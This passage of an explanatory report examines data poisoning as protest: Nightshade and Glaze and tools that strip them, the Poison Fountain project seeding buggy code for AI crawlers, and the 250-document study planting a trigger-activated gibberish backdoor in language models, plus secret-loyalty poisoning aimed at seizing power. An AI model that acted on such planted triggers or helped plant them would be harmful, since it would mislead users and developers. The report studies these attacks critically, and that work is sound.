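Shan and colleagues' most quoted claim is that fewer than 100 poisoned images can control what Stable Diffusion XL draws for a prompt. That figure applies to an update with 100,000 new images. If those resembled LAION-Aesthetic, only about 100 of them would relate to dragons, so 100 poisoned dragon images would make up half of the new dragon material. The model's original training included far more dragon images, but the update weakened what it had learned from them.

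A company that trains a new model on the full dataset is much harder to attack. When Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and averaged 2% of that number. They also published the "semantic frequency" of ten concepts, which is the share of LAION-Aesthetic related to each concept, counting synonyms and near neighbours. For "dragon" it is 0.104%, or 624,000 of 600 million images, and 2% of that is about 12,500 poisoned pictures.

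| Concept | Semantic frequency | Related images among 600 million | Poisoned pictures needed, at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,400 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| Face | 0.85% | 5.1 million | 102,000 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

The last column is an extrapolation, since nobody has run this experiment at full scale. It assumes that the 2% rule, which comes from a model trained on a million images, still holds for a dataset 600 times as large. The rule may also be too optimistic. In the smaller dataset, the average concept had 2,260 related images, and 2% of that is 45 images, but 50 images succeeded only 70–80% of the time.

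Even so, a thousand fantasy artists could produce 12,500 pictures by making a dozen or so each, and the processing would take each artist about 20 minutes on a powerful graphics card. Getting the pictures into the training set would be harder. A crawler would have to collect all 12,500, and the developer's filters would have to let every one through. The pictures would also have to push "dragon" toward the same wrong concept, because the method depends on consistency. If some artists' dragons registered as cats and others' as chairs, they would presumably interfere with each other much as ordinary pictures do. Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney, for example, could poison its own pictures of Cinderella and coordinate with other owners on "mermaid".

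Artists also can't poison pictures that companies already have. Shawn Shan, the lead researcher, confirmed in an interview with The Markup, reproduced in Donestech's *Meet Nightshade*, that Nightshade works only on pictures scraped after an artist has treated them. Developers can keep using datasets from before 2024 without any risk from Nightshade.

### Removing the perturbations

Shan and colleagues tested several defences a developer might use against Nightshade. They discarded the images that were hardest for the model to learn, filtered out images that matched their captions poorly, and replaced the captions with machine-generated ones. The filters caught fewer than half of the poisoned images, and none of these measures lowered the attack's success rate by more than about six percentage points. The researchers warned that a filter customised for Nightshade might do better.

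Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built LightShed, a program that detects and removes the perturbations Nightshade adds to pictures. Because anyone can download Nightshade, they could run it on ordinary pictures to produce as many pairs of clean and poisoned versions as they liked. They trained a neural network on such examples to reconstruct the perturbation in a picture. If the network finds one, the program flags the picture and subtracts the perturbation. In their tests, LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. They also report that it removed the poison effectively, and that a single network could handle several protection tools, including Glaze.

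The Chicago team keeps Glaze's code private to make such attacks harder, but an attacker who can run the program doesn't need its code. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, found that the perturbations from both Glaze and Nightshade form regular patterns that follow the content of the picture. Applying both tools to the same picture made these patterns easier to detect.

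A year before LightShed, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando et al., 2024) seriously challenged Glaze, which it tested along with two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Its most effective method, Noisy Upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture and then runs it through a program that enlarges and sharpens images. Because the program was trained to clean up noisy images, it removes much of the perturbation along with the noise. Both steps use standard tools that are older than Glaze.

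Hönig and colleagues imitated ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each prompt, they made one picture with a model fine-tuned on cleaned-up protected art and another with a model fine-tuned on unprotected art, then asked five online workers which was better. A tool's score was the share of choices that went to the picture based on protected art, so 50% would mean the protection had no remaining effect. After Noisy Upscaling, the median score for each tool was above 40%. Glaze scored 30% even when the researchers did not try to remove it, although its original evaluation implied at most 10%. The researchers had simply used a different, widely available fine-tuning program.

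The judges were online workers rather than artists, and most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part. An artist might notice failures that an online worker would miss. But the workers' opinion is arguably more relevant to lost income, because most people who might buy an imitation instead of an original are not artists either. The study did not test Nightshade.

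Two papers from 2026 add newer evidence, though neither tested Glaze or Nightshade. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to general-purpose image models, including FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with simple instructions such as "Denoise this image". In one experiment, they fine-tuned a generator on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. A classifier ranked Van Gogh among the three likeliest artists for only 1.3% of the resulting pictures. When FLUX cleaned the paintings first, the figure was 74.6%. Even then, Van Gogh was the classifier's first choice for only 4.1% of the pictures, so the imitations were far from perfect.

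Their other style-mimicry experiment, which used photographs of cats, is weaker evidence. The 15 raters in the main study showed no significant preference between pictures made from unprotected photographs and pictures made from Mist-protected ones, so either Mist had done little or the study was too small to show its effect. Pleimling and colleagues also found that LightShed removed Mist poorly, so although it detects Nightshade almost perfectly, it may not clean every kind of picture equally well. Across all their experiments, including those on watermarks and protected photographs of faces, newer and larger models generally removed protections better. Forgers will therefore get better tools without any special effort, while a picture posted in 2023 keeps the protection it had then.

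Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, give artists slightly more reason for hope. They applied six other protection methods to 300 artworks and tested whether each picture passed a threshold, set by human raters, at which about half of the imitations lost the style or were too distorted to use. After Noisy Upscaling, the best method at its highest strength still protected about half of the artworks. Hönig and colleagues' claim that forgers can easily bypass all existing protections may therefore be too broad. But Kang and colleagues scored the imitations automatically, which Hönig and colleagues consider unreliable, and the highest strength makes the changes to the artwork more visible. Most of their experiments also used Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from 2022, and they leave open whether the results apply to protection methods designed for newer kinds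 of model such as FLUX and Qwen-Image.

The same treatment protected some pictures far better than others, and pictures that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the rest. Until recently, artists had no practical way to tell which pictures would be hard to protect. Kang and colleagues built a program that predicts how well a picture will be protected before the artist posts it. After Noisy Upscaling, 74% of the pictures the program had approved passed the threshold by one measure of style, compared with 33% of those it had flagged.

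### Whether weak protection is better than none

The Glaze Project responded to Hönig and colleagues in 2024. It confirmed that Noisy Upscaling significantly affected the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0, and it released version 2.1 to resist the method. It also argued that the method destroys part of the artwork, because the upscaler replaces many original pixels with guesses. A forger who removes more of the perturbation also loses more of the style, especially in faces and textured work. The project later added that Hönig and colleagues' own code produced better pictures than the version the project had first tested, which weakens this argument somewhat.

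The team argues more broadly that no security tool is perfect. People use anti-virus programs and spam filters even though attackers sometimes get past them, and the developers then issue updates. The comparison fails in one important respect, because an anti-virus update protects the computer that installs it, but Glaze 2.1 could not strengthen the protection on pictures that forgers had already downloaded. An artist can post a new version of a picture, but old copies may survive in web archives.

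Temporary protection may still be worth having, since an artist may keep some commissions if Glaze stops careless imitators for a year. But Hönig and colleagues worry that artists will trust the tool and post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The value of Glaze therefore depends on what the artist would do without it. Artists who have to post everything anyway lose only a little image quality and some processing time, but those who were about to take their portfolios down, as many in the Chicago survey were considering, could end up worse off if they rely on Glaze and leave them online.

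### Whether poisoning deters scraping

Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade helps artists even when developers detect poisoned pictures, because a developer who filters them out is no longer training on them. Nightshade would then work as a "do-not-train" filter that developers have a selfish reason to respect.

This argument is sound as long as the developer discards the pictures. That would often make sense for a company with hundreds of millions of images, since one more picture of a dragon adds little and a badly cleaned one could do harm. But someone who wants to copy a particular artist's style needs those 20 pictures, can't replace them with others, and will take the trouble to clean them. Nightshade may therefore keep a picture out of a large dataset, but it is unlikely to protect an artist from a determined imitator, the problem that started the artists' campaign.

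The argument also means abandoning the goal of damaging the model, because a company that deletes poisoned pictures loses only the data, as it would in a data strike. Developers have a reason to filter out poisoned pictures only if the pictures would otherwise hurt their models. If a new kind of model were immune to the perturbations, developers could train on the pictures as they are and would have no reason to heed the do-not-train signal. It is unclear whether the newest models are immune, because the published Nightshade tests used models from 2023 or earlier.

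The Chicago researchers told MediaNama that their goal was to make training on unlicensed data more expensive, "not to break models". If scraping costs enough, developers may prefer to buy licences. Axios' *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023) reports that Zhao likewise said he wanted to put a price on unethical behaviour, and that he expected a "cat and mouse" game with developers.

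Poisoning deters developers only if dealing with it costs them a significant amount compared with the price of a licence. This seemed possible before LightShed, because the known filters missed most poisoned pictures and threw out many clean ones. Now the main expense is running a detector over the dataset. The compilers of large datasets already check automatically whether captions match images, so one more check would probably add little expense. False alarms wouldn't be a serious problem either. If a detector wrongly rejected one clean picture in 10,000, a dataset of 600 million would lose only 60,000.

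The detector could still miss some poisoned images. The Chicago team can change Nightshade, and a detector trained on the old version might not recognise the new one. A developer who found the damage only after training could lose a lot of money, since the first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train. Shan and colleagues think such a developer would have little choice but to go back to an earlier version of the model. A careful company limits this loss by keeping earlier versions and testing new ones before release. Small companies and hobbyists who update public models with whatever they can scrape are more at risk. Some of them are the people least likely to respect an opt-out, so Nightshade may deter them more than it deters the large companies artists have sued.

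Poisoning could also harm people who have done nothing to artists, because a corrupted base model would fail for all its users and for other developers who build on it. Zhao responded to a related worry, that other people might use poisoning to make a model produce offensive pictures, by saying that developers "are responsible for what their models produce". That may be right about developers' duties, but the poisoner would still share responsibility.

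There is no published evidence that Nightshade has persuaded a developer to buy licences. Artists have won at least one concession by other means. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator that could imitate the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and people used it to make huge numbers of pictures. After a public argument about copyright, OpenAI announced that it would block some requests for images in the styles of living artists, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement of LightShed.

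### How many people use the tools, and what damage they have done

By March 2025 people had downloaded Glaze more than five million times and Nightshade more than two million times, according to Chicago magazine. A few months later the LightShed project page put the combined total at over 8.8 million. These downloads show strong interest, but they don't measure how many poisoned pictures are online, because one artist may download several versions and someone who downloads Nightshade may never post a picture treated with it. Nobody has published a count of poisoned pictures in a commercial training set.

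No one has documented Nightshade damaging a commercial model. The only recorded damage is to models that Shan and colleagues trained or updated themselves. The drawbacks for artists are better established. They spend time processing their work, and some of it looks slightly worse afterwards. Some may also post more work than they would if they knew how weak the protection was.

Companies could have suffered damage without disclosing it. A developer who found poisoned data during testing would have little reason to announce it, and could filter the data and train again. Serious damage to a released model would be harder to hide, because users would notice if a popular generator drew cats when they asked for dogs.

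## Website owners who feed false text to AI crawlers

Website owners can try to damage language models by sending false or meaningless text to AI crawlers, much as Nightshade's users hope to damage image generators. The text may then end up in a training set. The best-known project of this kind is Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026 and supplies such text to any site owner who wants it.

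### Poison Fountain

Members of the Poison Fountain project work for major American AI companies, according to an anonymous insider who spoke to the technology site The Register. In a project statement quoted by Futurism, the members agree with AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and say "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The insider argued that "what's left is weapons" because nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

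Most artists who use Glaze and Nightshade want consent or payment. Poison Fountain asks for neither, because its members fear the technology itself, and a developer who paid for every page would still be building it. In this respect they are closer to CLODO, the French group that wrecked computers in the 1980s, than to the Nottingham knitters.

The project asks site owners to put links in their pages that human visitors can't see. Crawlers follow the links and collect the project's material, which is mostly computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. After The Register's report appeared, programmers argued about the idea in *Poison Fountain*, a thread that the user atomic128 started on the forum Hacker News. One said that another language model writes the code and that the code differs every time. If so, AI developers can't remove it just by searching for known passages.

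A commenter posted a sample to show how hard the errors are to spot. The code calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite, but it gives the Earth's mean radius as 7,381 kilometres instead of 6,371, and it subtracts the satellite's altitude from the radius instead of adding it. A reader skimming the code could easily miss both mistakes. But for any satellite in low orbit, the subtraction means the program has to calculate the arcsine of a number greater than one, which doesn't exist, so it stops with an error message. A developer who ran the code before training on it would notice immediately. The wrong radius is better sabotage because on its own it would make the answer about one and a half degrees too large without causing an error message.

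Several commenters thought the large laboratories would filter out the false text. They said these companies employ big teams to assess data, and also train small models to predict whether a batch of text will improve a large one. One suggested that the companies would use the poisoned text to improve their filters. Another replied that "Any rat who rejects all poisons without error would surely starve", meaning that a filter strict enough to catch everything would also throw out a lot of good data. All were anonymous, so it is hard to know which of them had seen such filters at work.

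At least two free tools use the project's material unless the site owner picks another source. They are *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for discussion-forum software, and *miasma 0.1.17*, a trap for crawlers. By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing online movement. This evidence doesn't show how many sites serve the material or whether any developer has trained a model on it, and no developer has publicly reported damage from it.

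### Traps for crawlers

Site owners were trapping crawlers before Poison Fountain existed, often for a more practical reason. Crawlers can make so many requests that they slow a site down and raise its owner's bandwidth bill. The owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but their operators can ignore the request. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that a man identified as Aaron noticed that Facebook's crawler had hit his site more than 30 million times. He then wrote a crawler trap, named Nepenthes after a carnivorous plant, which he hoped would give robots.txt "teeth".

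The program Nepenthes traps crawlers by tarpitting, an anti-spam technique. Its pages link only to more of its own pages, so a crawler that follows every link never gets out. Aaron, its developer, told users that crawlers stay stuck in the maze for months. Nepenthes can also feed them "Markov babble", text generated by choosing each word based on which words usually follow the previous one. Any few words in a row look like English, but the text as a whole makes no sense.

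The maze wastes the crawler's time, but the babble is less likely to damage a model, because developers can detect it fairly easily. One commenter in atomic128's thread pointed out that search companies were filtering out this kind of text 20 years ago, when spammers used it to fill fake web pages.

Cloudflare, an internet company with many customers who block AI crawlers, released its own maze for crawlers, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. In its announcement, *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth*, Cloudflare explained that it did not want to add misinformation to the web, so it fills the maze with AI-written pages about real scientific facts unrelated to the site. The crawler's operator wastes money on irrelevant pages, and Cloudflare learns to recognise the crawler, since hardly any human would click that far. AI-written pages can still contain mistakes, and a reader commenting under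 Bruce Schneier's post *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) objected that no site owner should want an AI publishing unchecked text on their domain.

AI Labyrinth is not data poisoning, though it makes crawlers less effective. A site owner who turns it on to save bandwidth is protecting the site. Running Nepenthes with the babble switched on is sabotage if the owner opposes AI training, because the owner hopes the text will harm the model.

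*Discourse Poison Fountain* is harder to classify because, by default, it tells crawlers in robots.txt not to read the poisoned pages. Only a crawler whose operator ignores the instruction gets the poison. One Hacker News commenter compared this to copy protection, in which companies that steal get poison instead of the real data that paying companies get. Another replied that the project's own statement reads nothing like that. The reply seems right about the members' aims, but the default is a problem for them, because a developer can avoid the poison by obeying robots.txt and keep building more powerful models with data from elsewhere.

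### What 250 documents did

SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that Poison Fountain draws on research into how little poisoned data can compromise a model. Hacker News commenters linked the project to a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those of the two largest sizes, received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or some 260 billion tokens for the largest. The rest, all of smaller sizes, received half or twice as many per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training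 set.

The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it the beginnings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the score by more than 50.

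The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The effect was almost the same in the largest models as in the smallest, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data. Yiming Zhang and others, who introduced the gibberish attack in 2024, used 0.1%. The table shows how many documents would make up 0.1% of the training data for each of the four model sizes, assuming 1,680 tokens per document, the average length of the poisoned documents in the newer study.

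| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents in 0.1% of the data | Share of the data in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Developers cannot protect themselves just by training on more text, because an attack takes a fixed number of poisoned documents, not a fixed percentage of the training data. One person can write the 250 web pages needed, and a developer who collects more of the web gives that person more places to put them. If the number grew in proportion to the data, poisoning a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would require about six million documents, far more than a small group could plant unnoticed. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, although nobody has tested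 this on models as large as the ones companies sell.

The same pattern appeared with other backdoors. The researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 to answer dangerous requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold hardly affected the result.

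An attacker would still have to get the documents into the training set and keep the backdoor working until the model is released. Getting them in seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini's estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that a dataset takes from Wikipedia. It is less certain that the backdoor would last, because developers adjust a model further before releasing it, and the study did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive those adjustments. Yiming Zhang's team had found that such backdoors can survive them, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters. In the English-to-German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

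### Why scattered bad code is a harder way to do damage

The 250-document study is poor evidence that Poison Fountain's method works. Poison Fountain's members want models to get worse in ordinary use, but the poisoned models in the study failed only when someone typed a trigger, a strange string of characters. Otherwise they wrote normally, as the researchers intended.

The two kinds of poison probably also differ in how much clean data they have to outweigh. The trigger appears practically nowhere outside the poisoned documents, so the rest of the training data doesn't weaken its association with gibberish. A faulty satellite calculation, however, has to outweigh the correct ones on the web, just as Nightshade's images have to outweigh clean pictures. Poisoned code should face this problem on a much larger scale than Nightshade, and its errors vary from sample to sample, so they don't reinforce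 one another as Nightshade's cat pictures did.

Later training may also undo the damage. Some Hacker News commenters argued that recent models gained much of their programming skill through reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards it for success. The developer can run the model's code to check whether it works. A model that repeated faults learned from bad examples would then receive fewer rewards, at least where the tests are good enough to catch those faults.

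The best evidence that false text can do harm without a trigger comes from medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false claims about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, which a language model wrote for about five dollars, and it raised harmful content in the poisoned model's answers by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical knowledge, so a developer relying on those tests would not have detected the poisoning.

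This gives Poison Fountain some support, because the false articles had to compete with accurate ones. But the effect was small, and the articles all dealt with one subject. It also isn't clear how the attack would scale. If the effect depends on the articles' share of the data, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would need about 200,000 such articles. The evidence so far suggests that it would be easier to push a model towards particular falsehoods on a narrow subject than to make it generally worse at programming.

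Other recent experiments show new ways to poison a model, but most of them require access that a website owner doesn't have. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the bad Terminator from the first film, which came out that year. Each training example in an attack like this can look harmless, so filtering might not prevent it. However, developers choose fine-tuning data far more carefully than they choose web pages.

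TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. She could do this because anyone can download and retrain such a model, which lets an attacker bypass the crawler and the developer's filters. The attack puts people who later download the altered copy at risk.

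Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) studied the stage of training that website owners can reach. They taught a model to give a chosen response to a chosen prompt without including either in the training text, so a developer searching the data would not find them. A group with the skill to do this could plant something specific in a model, but would probably have goals other than protest. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is about attackers who might give an advanced AI a secret loyalty and use it to seize power. Such an attacker would need the model to work well and keep its users' trust, whereas Poison Fountain's members want people to stop using it.

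### Chatbots that search the web

False text can reach a chatbot's users even if it was never used to train the model. Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question, read a few of the pages they find and write an answer from them, so a false page can change an answer as soon as the chatbot reads it.

*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) describes a case from February 2026. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries above Google's search results and ChatGPT repeated his claims. Anthropic's Claude did not. When some of the chatbots' answers suggested that the article might be a joke, Germain added a line saying that it was not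 satire, and the chatbots seemed to give the article more weight for a while.

The chatbots found Germain's article by searching, so the hoax had little to do with training data, despite the title of Schneier's post. The article had been online for only a day, and a developer takes months to train and release a large model. His page was closer to the altered stop signs that fool image-recognition models, because it misled a finished model and its effect could end as soon as the search turned up something better. On the day Schneier published his post, one of his readers asked another chatbot, Grok, the same question and got an accurate account of the hoax.

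Germain's trick worked because nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that AI tools are reliable on a topic like Plato's main ideas, where many sources agree, but are much easier to fool about products, local businesses or recent news. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take his title with an article about a later contest, the chatbot still named Germain. He thought this was mainly because other pages, including his own BBC article exposing the hoax, had repeated his claim by then.

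Most people who exploit this weakness want money. Germain found companies using it to influence what chatbots say about health products and personal finance. He also mentioned a study in which ChatGPT was asked to name the best product of a given type. In about 44% of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. These companies aren't sabotaging the chatbot, since they want people to trust its answers.

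Some opponents of AI post false stories online for AI systems to pick up. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users AI summaries falsely stating that President Trump had died of rabies after Vice President Vance infected him. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) traces the claim partly to r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members invent such stories. By August the group had 46,000 followers and the error appeared to have been fixed, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire.

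The hoax is better documented than any damage from Poison Fountain, and it needed no hidden links or knowledge of machine learning. It also did less lasting harm to the technology. DuckDuckGo's summaries relied on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody had to retrain those models to correct the answer. Some of the posts may end up in future training data, alongside a very large number of accurate reports about the same two men.

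### Who pays if the poison works

A developer who catches the false text pays for the filtering and perhaps loses some good data. A developer who misses it may release a worse model, but loses money mainly when customers get bad answers and leave. The sabotage therefore puts pressure on the company by harming its users. The Glasgow dockers' slow and clumsy work also did some harm to the shipowners' customers, but those customers could see that their cargo was late, while AI users may not be able to tell that an answer is wrong.

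A person who asks an image generator for a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake and try again, but someone who gets wrong code or medical advice often can't tell. A programmer may not notice a wrong constant in a formula, and the people who later use the program may not know that an AI wrote part of it. A patient who asks about a vaccine is even less likely to spot an error, and may be asking because a doctor is expensive or far away. False answers would do the most harm to the people least able to check them, who had no part in deciding how developers collect training data.

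One Hacker News commenter asked whether the project could backfire if somebody took an AI's medical advice and died. Another, answering a similar worry about unsafe models, wrote that "Loss in trust of LLM output cannot come soon enough." This view has some merit, since people who trust chatbots less might check more of what they read, and chatbots make serious mistakes even without sabotage. But people would lose that trust only after some of them had been misled. Germain says that users rarely click through to the source of an AI answer, even though companies already manipulate what chatbots tell them about their health.

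Poisoning would also burden AI companies unevenly, because the largest can afford the best filters and already hold data from before it began. A commenter in atomic128's thread therefore worried that Poison Fountain would strengthen the existing oligopoly, and another noted that industry insiders with shares in their employers might not mind. Site owners who relay the project's material also take a risk, because they are publishing text they haven't read, from people whose names they don't know, on their own domains. The rabies hoax hurt DuckDuckGo even though the company had spent that year attracting users who wanted to avoid AI and offered them a search page without it.

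Poison Fountain's members might accept all these drawbacks if the poison delayed a technology they consider a threat to humanity. One of their defenders on Hacker News argued that any period in which AI is worse gives people time for "a real action". Another commenter expected the companies to continue anyway, with less stable and less safe models. On the evidence so far, a small group is more likely to plant a few hidden faults in a model than to slow its development, and people who fear powerful AI have more reason than most to worry about such faults.

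## Gig workers who mislead the software that manages them

Drivers and couriers who work through apps supply data to software that also decides what they earn. This is an example of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price and rate work and to discipline workers. Poison Fountain's members would be glad to see language models fail, but drivers depend on their apps for jobs. Most of the tricks drivers play on the apps are therefore meant to increase their earnings rather than break the software.

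### How Uber sets pay

When Uber came to the UK, it based fares on the distance and duration of the trip and kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London. Its software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the place, the time, the chance that the passenger or driver will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers can't see what the passenger paid.

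Data protection law offered a way around this, because it entitles drivers to a copy of their own records. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had obtained the records through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

In the year after the change, average pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 an hour after inflation, counting all the time a driver was logged in and available. Uber prefers to count only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, and by that measure pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91. All these figures are before fuel, insurance and repairs. The first measure fell by 14% and the second by only 3%, so most of the loss came from longer waits between jobs. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more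 time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Uber doesn't pay for this time, so it can put more drivers on the road at no extra cost.

Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, as the company says, but the median rose to 29%. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others. It tended to take a larger share of expensive trips. Of the 114 drivers with records covering the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

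These drivers had volunteered through a campaigning organisation, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The study also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes at the time, such as an influx of new drivers.

Drivers also lost much of what they had learned about which trips were worth taking. When Binns and colleagues used a statistical model trained on 2022 trips to predict pay in 2023, it did far worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 well, which suggests that experienced drivers could eventually learn the new patterns. In the meantime, many were guessing at the rules. Some suspected that Uber offered them fewer jobs after they turned one down, and one said the system was "indirectly forcing the driver to accept". Drivers whose pay held up accepted slightly more jobs than the others, but that doesn't show that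 Uber punished refusals.

### Four ways to change what the software receives

Software that assigns and prices jobs depends on signals that drivers control, mainly whether they are available, which jobs they accept and where their phones are. Drivers have found ways to manipulate each of these signals.

In 2019, ride-hailing drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps at the same moment. The software then registered many passengers and few drivers, and raised fares. Once fares were high enough, the drivers logged back in. This is best described as gaming, which means using a system's rules to get a result its operator did not intend while relying on the system to keep working. The drivers really were offline, but they had staged the shortage, since they were still in the car park and ready to drive. If a group did the same thing to make the pricing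 unusable until Uber agreed to better terms, that would be sabotage.

In 2019 Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two drivers for DoorDash, the largest food delivery company in the United States, started #DeclineNow, a campaign to turn down badly paid orders. They had noticed that when one driver declined an order, the app seemed to offer it to another for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents. They urged drivers to decline anything under $7. A labour group calculated that drivers lost money on nearly a third of DoorDash orders after basic expenses.

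The campaign is refusal, for the same reason as the courier's decision to decline badly paid jobs. *Common Ground* (2026), a workshop page from FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, lists the campaign among strategies that change how an algorithm behaves. That is accurate, but refusal can do this without damaging the system or deceiving anyone.

Amazon Flex pays people to deliver parcels and groceries in their own cars. In 2020, drivers near Chicago were hanging phones in trees beside pickup points. The software favoured the nearest phone when it offered short-notice jobs, so drivers who had linked their own phones to the ones in the trees got offers a moment before everyone else. These drivers were gaming the software, which most directly hurt other drivers. There is no sign that they objected to the software itself.

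In Indonesia, some drivers for the ride-hailing companies Gojek and Grab use unofficial apps that report a false position. A motorcycle-taxi driver can appear to be at the entrance of a busy station while waiting a few streets away. Some drivers do this to jump the queue, and others because they can't park where the software expects them to wait. This is usually gaming rather than sabotage, because the driver wants the app to send a passenger. It may occasionally help the service by keeping a crowd of motorcycles from blocking the station entrance. Binns and colleagues cite research in Jakarta which found that drivers' own understanding of the city's transport market can complement the platform's as well as challenge it.

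| Practice | Signal | What the software receives | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging off together | Availability | A staged shortage | Gaming, or sabotage if the aim is to make pricing fail |
| #DeclineNow | Jobs accepted | A true refusal | Refusal |
| Phones near pickup points | Location | The position of a phone, not of the driver | Gaming |
| Location-faking apps | Location | A false position | Usually gaming |

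Clear sabotage seems to be rare in this kind of work. Researchers who searched forums, newspapers and academic articles found 30 cases in which users or workers acted together to influence a platform or a monitoring system. Eight of these involved only sharing information, such as Uber drivers telling each other whether an area with supposedly high fares was worth the trip. Only one involved physical destruction, by truck drivers who smashed the electronic devices that log their working hours.

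Gaming can even help the employer. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson studied the "tricks" that Amazon warehouse workers use against the system that tracks their productivity. They draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where the men made a game of beating their quotas. The game made dull work bearable, but it also led the men to produce more for the company. Similarly, a driver who spends the evening working out how to trigger higher fares is still available for work.

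### Why #DeclineNow needs a shortage of drivers

A campaign to decline low-paying orders can raise pay without rewarding the workers who take part. Computer scientists used a simple mathematical model of one such campaign, #DeclineNow, to show why.

The model has a fixed number of drivers and one new order a minute. The software offers each order to a randomly chosen idle driver, starting at $4. If the driver declines, the software adds 25 cents and picks an idle driver at random again, possibly the same one. Each delivery takes 30 minutes. Campaign members decline any offer below $7, while everyone else accepts any offer. An average trip of six miles costs the driver $3.60, so a $4 order leaves 40 cents and a $7 order leaves $3.40.

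With one order a minute and 30 minutes per delivery, there is enough work for 30 drivers. If there are 30 drivers or fewer, at most one is idle at any moment. When that driver is a campaign member, no other driver is available, and the offer rises in 12 steps to $7. Each driver completes two deliveries an hour, so a member earns $6 an hour more than a non-member. Non-members gain nothing from the campaign, so they have a good reason to join.

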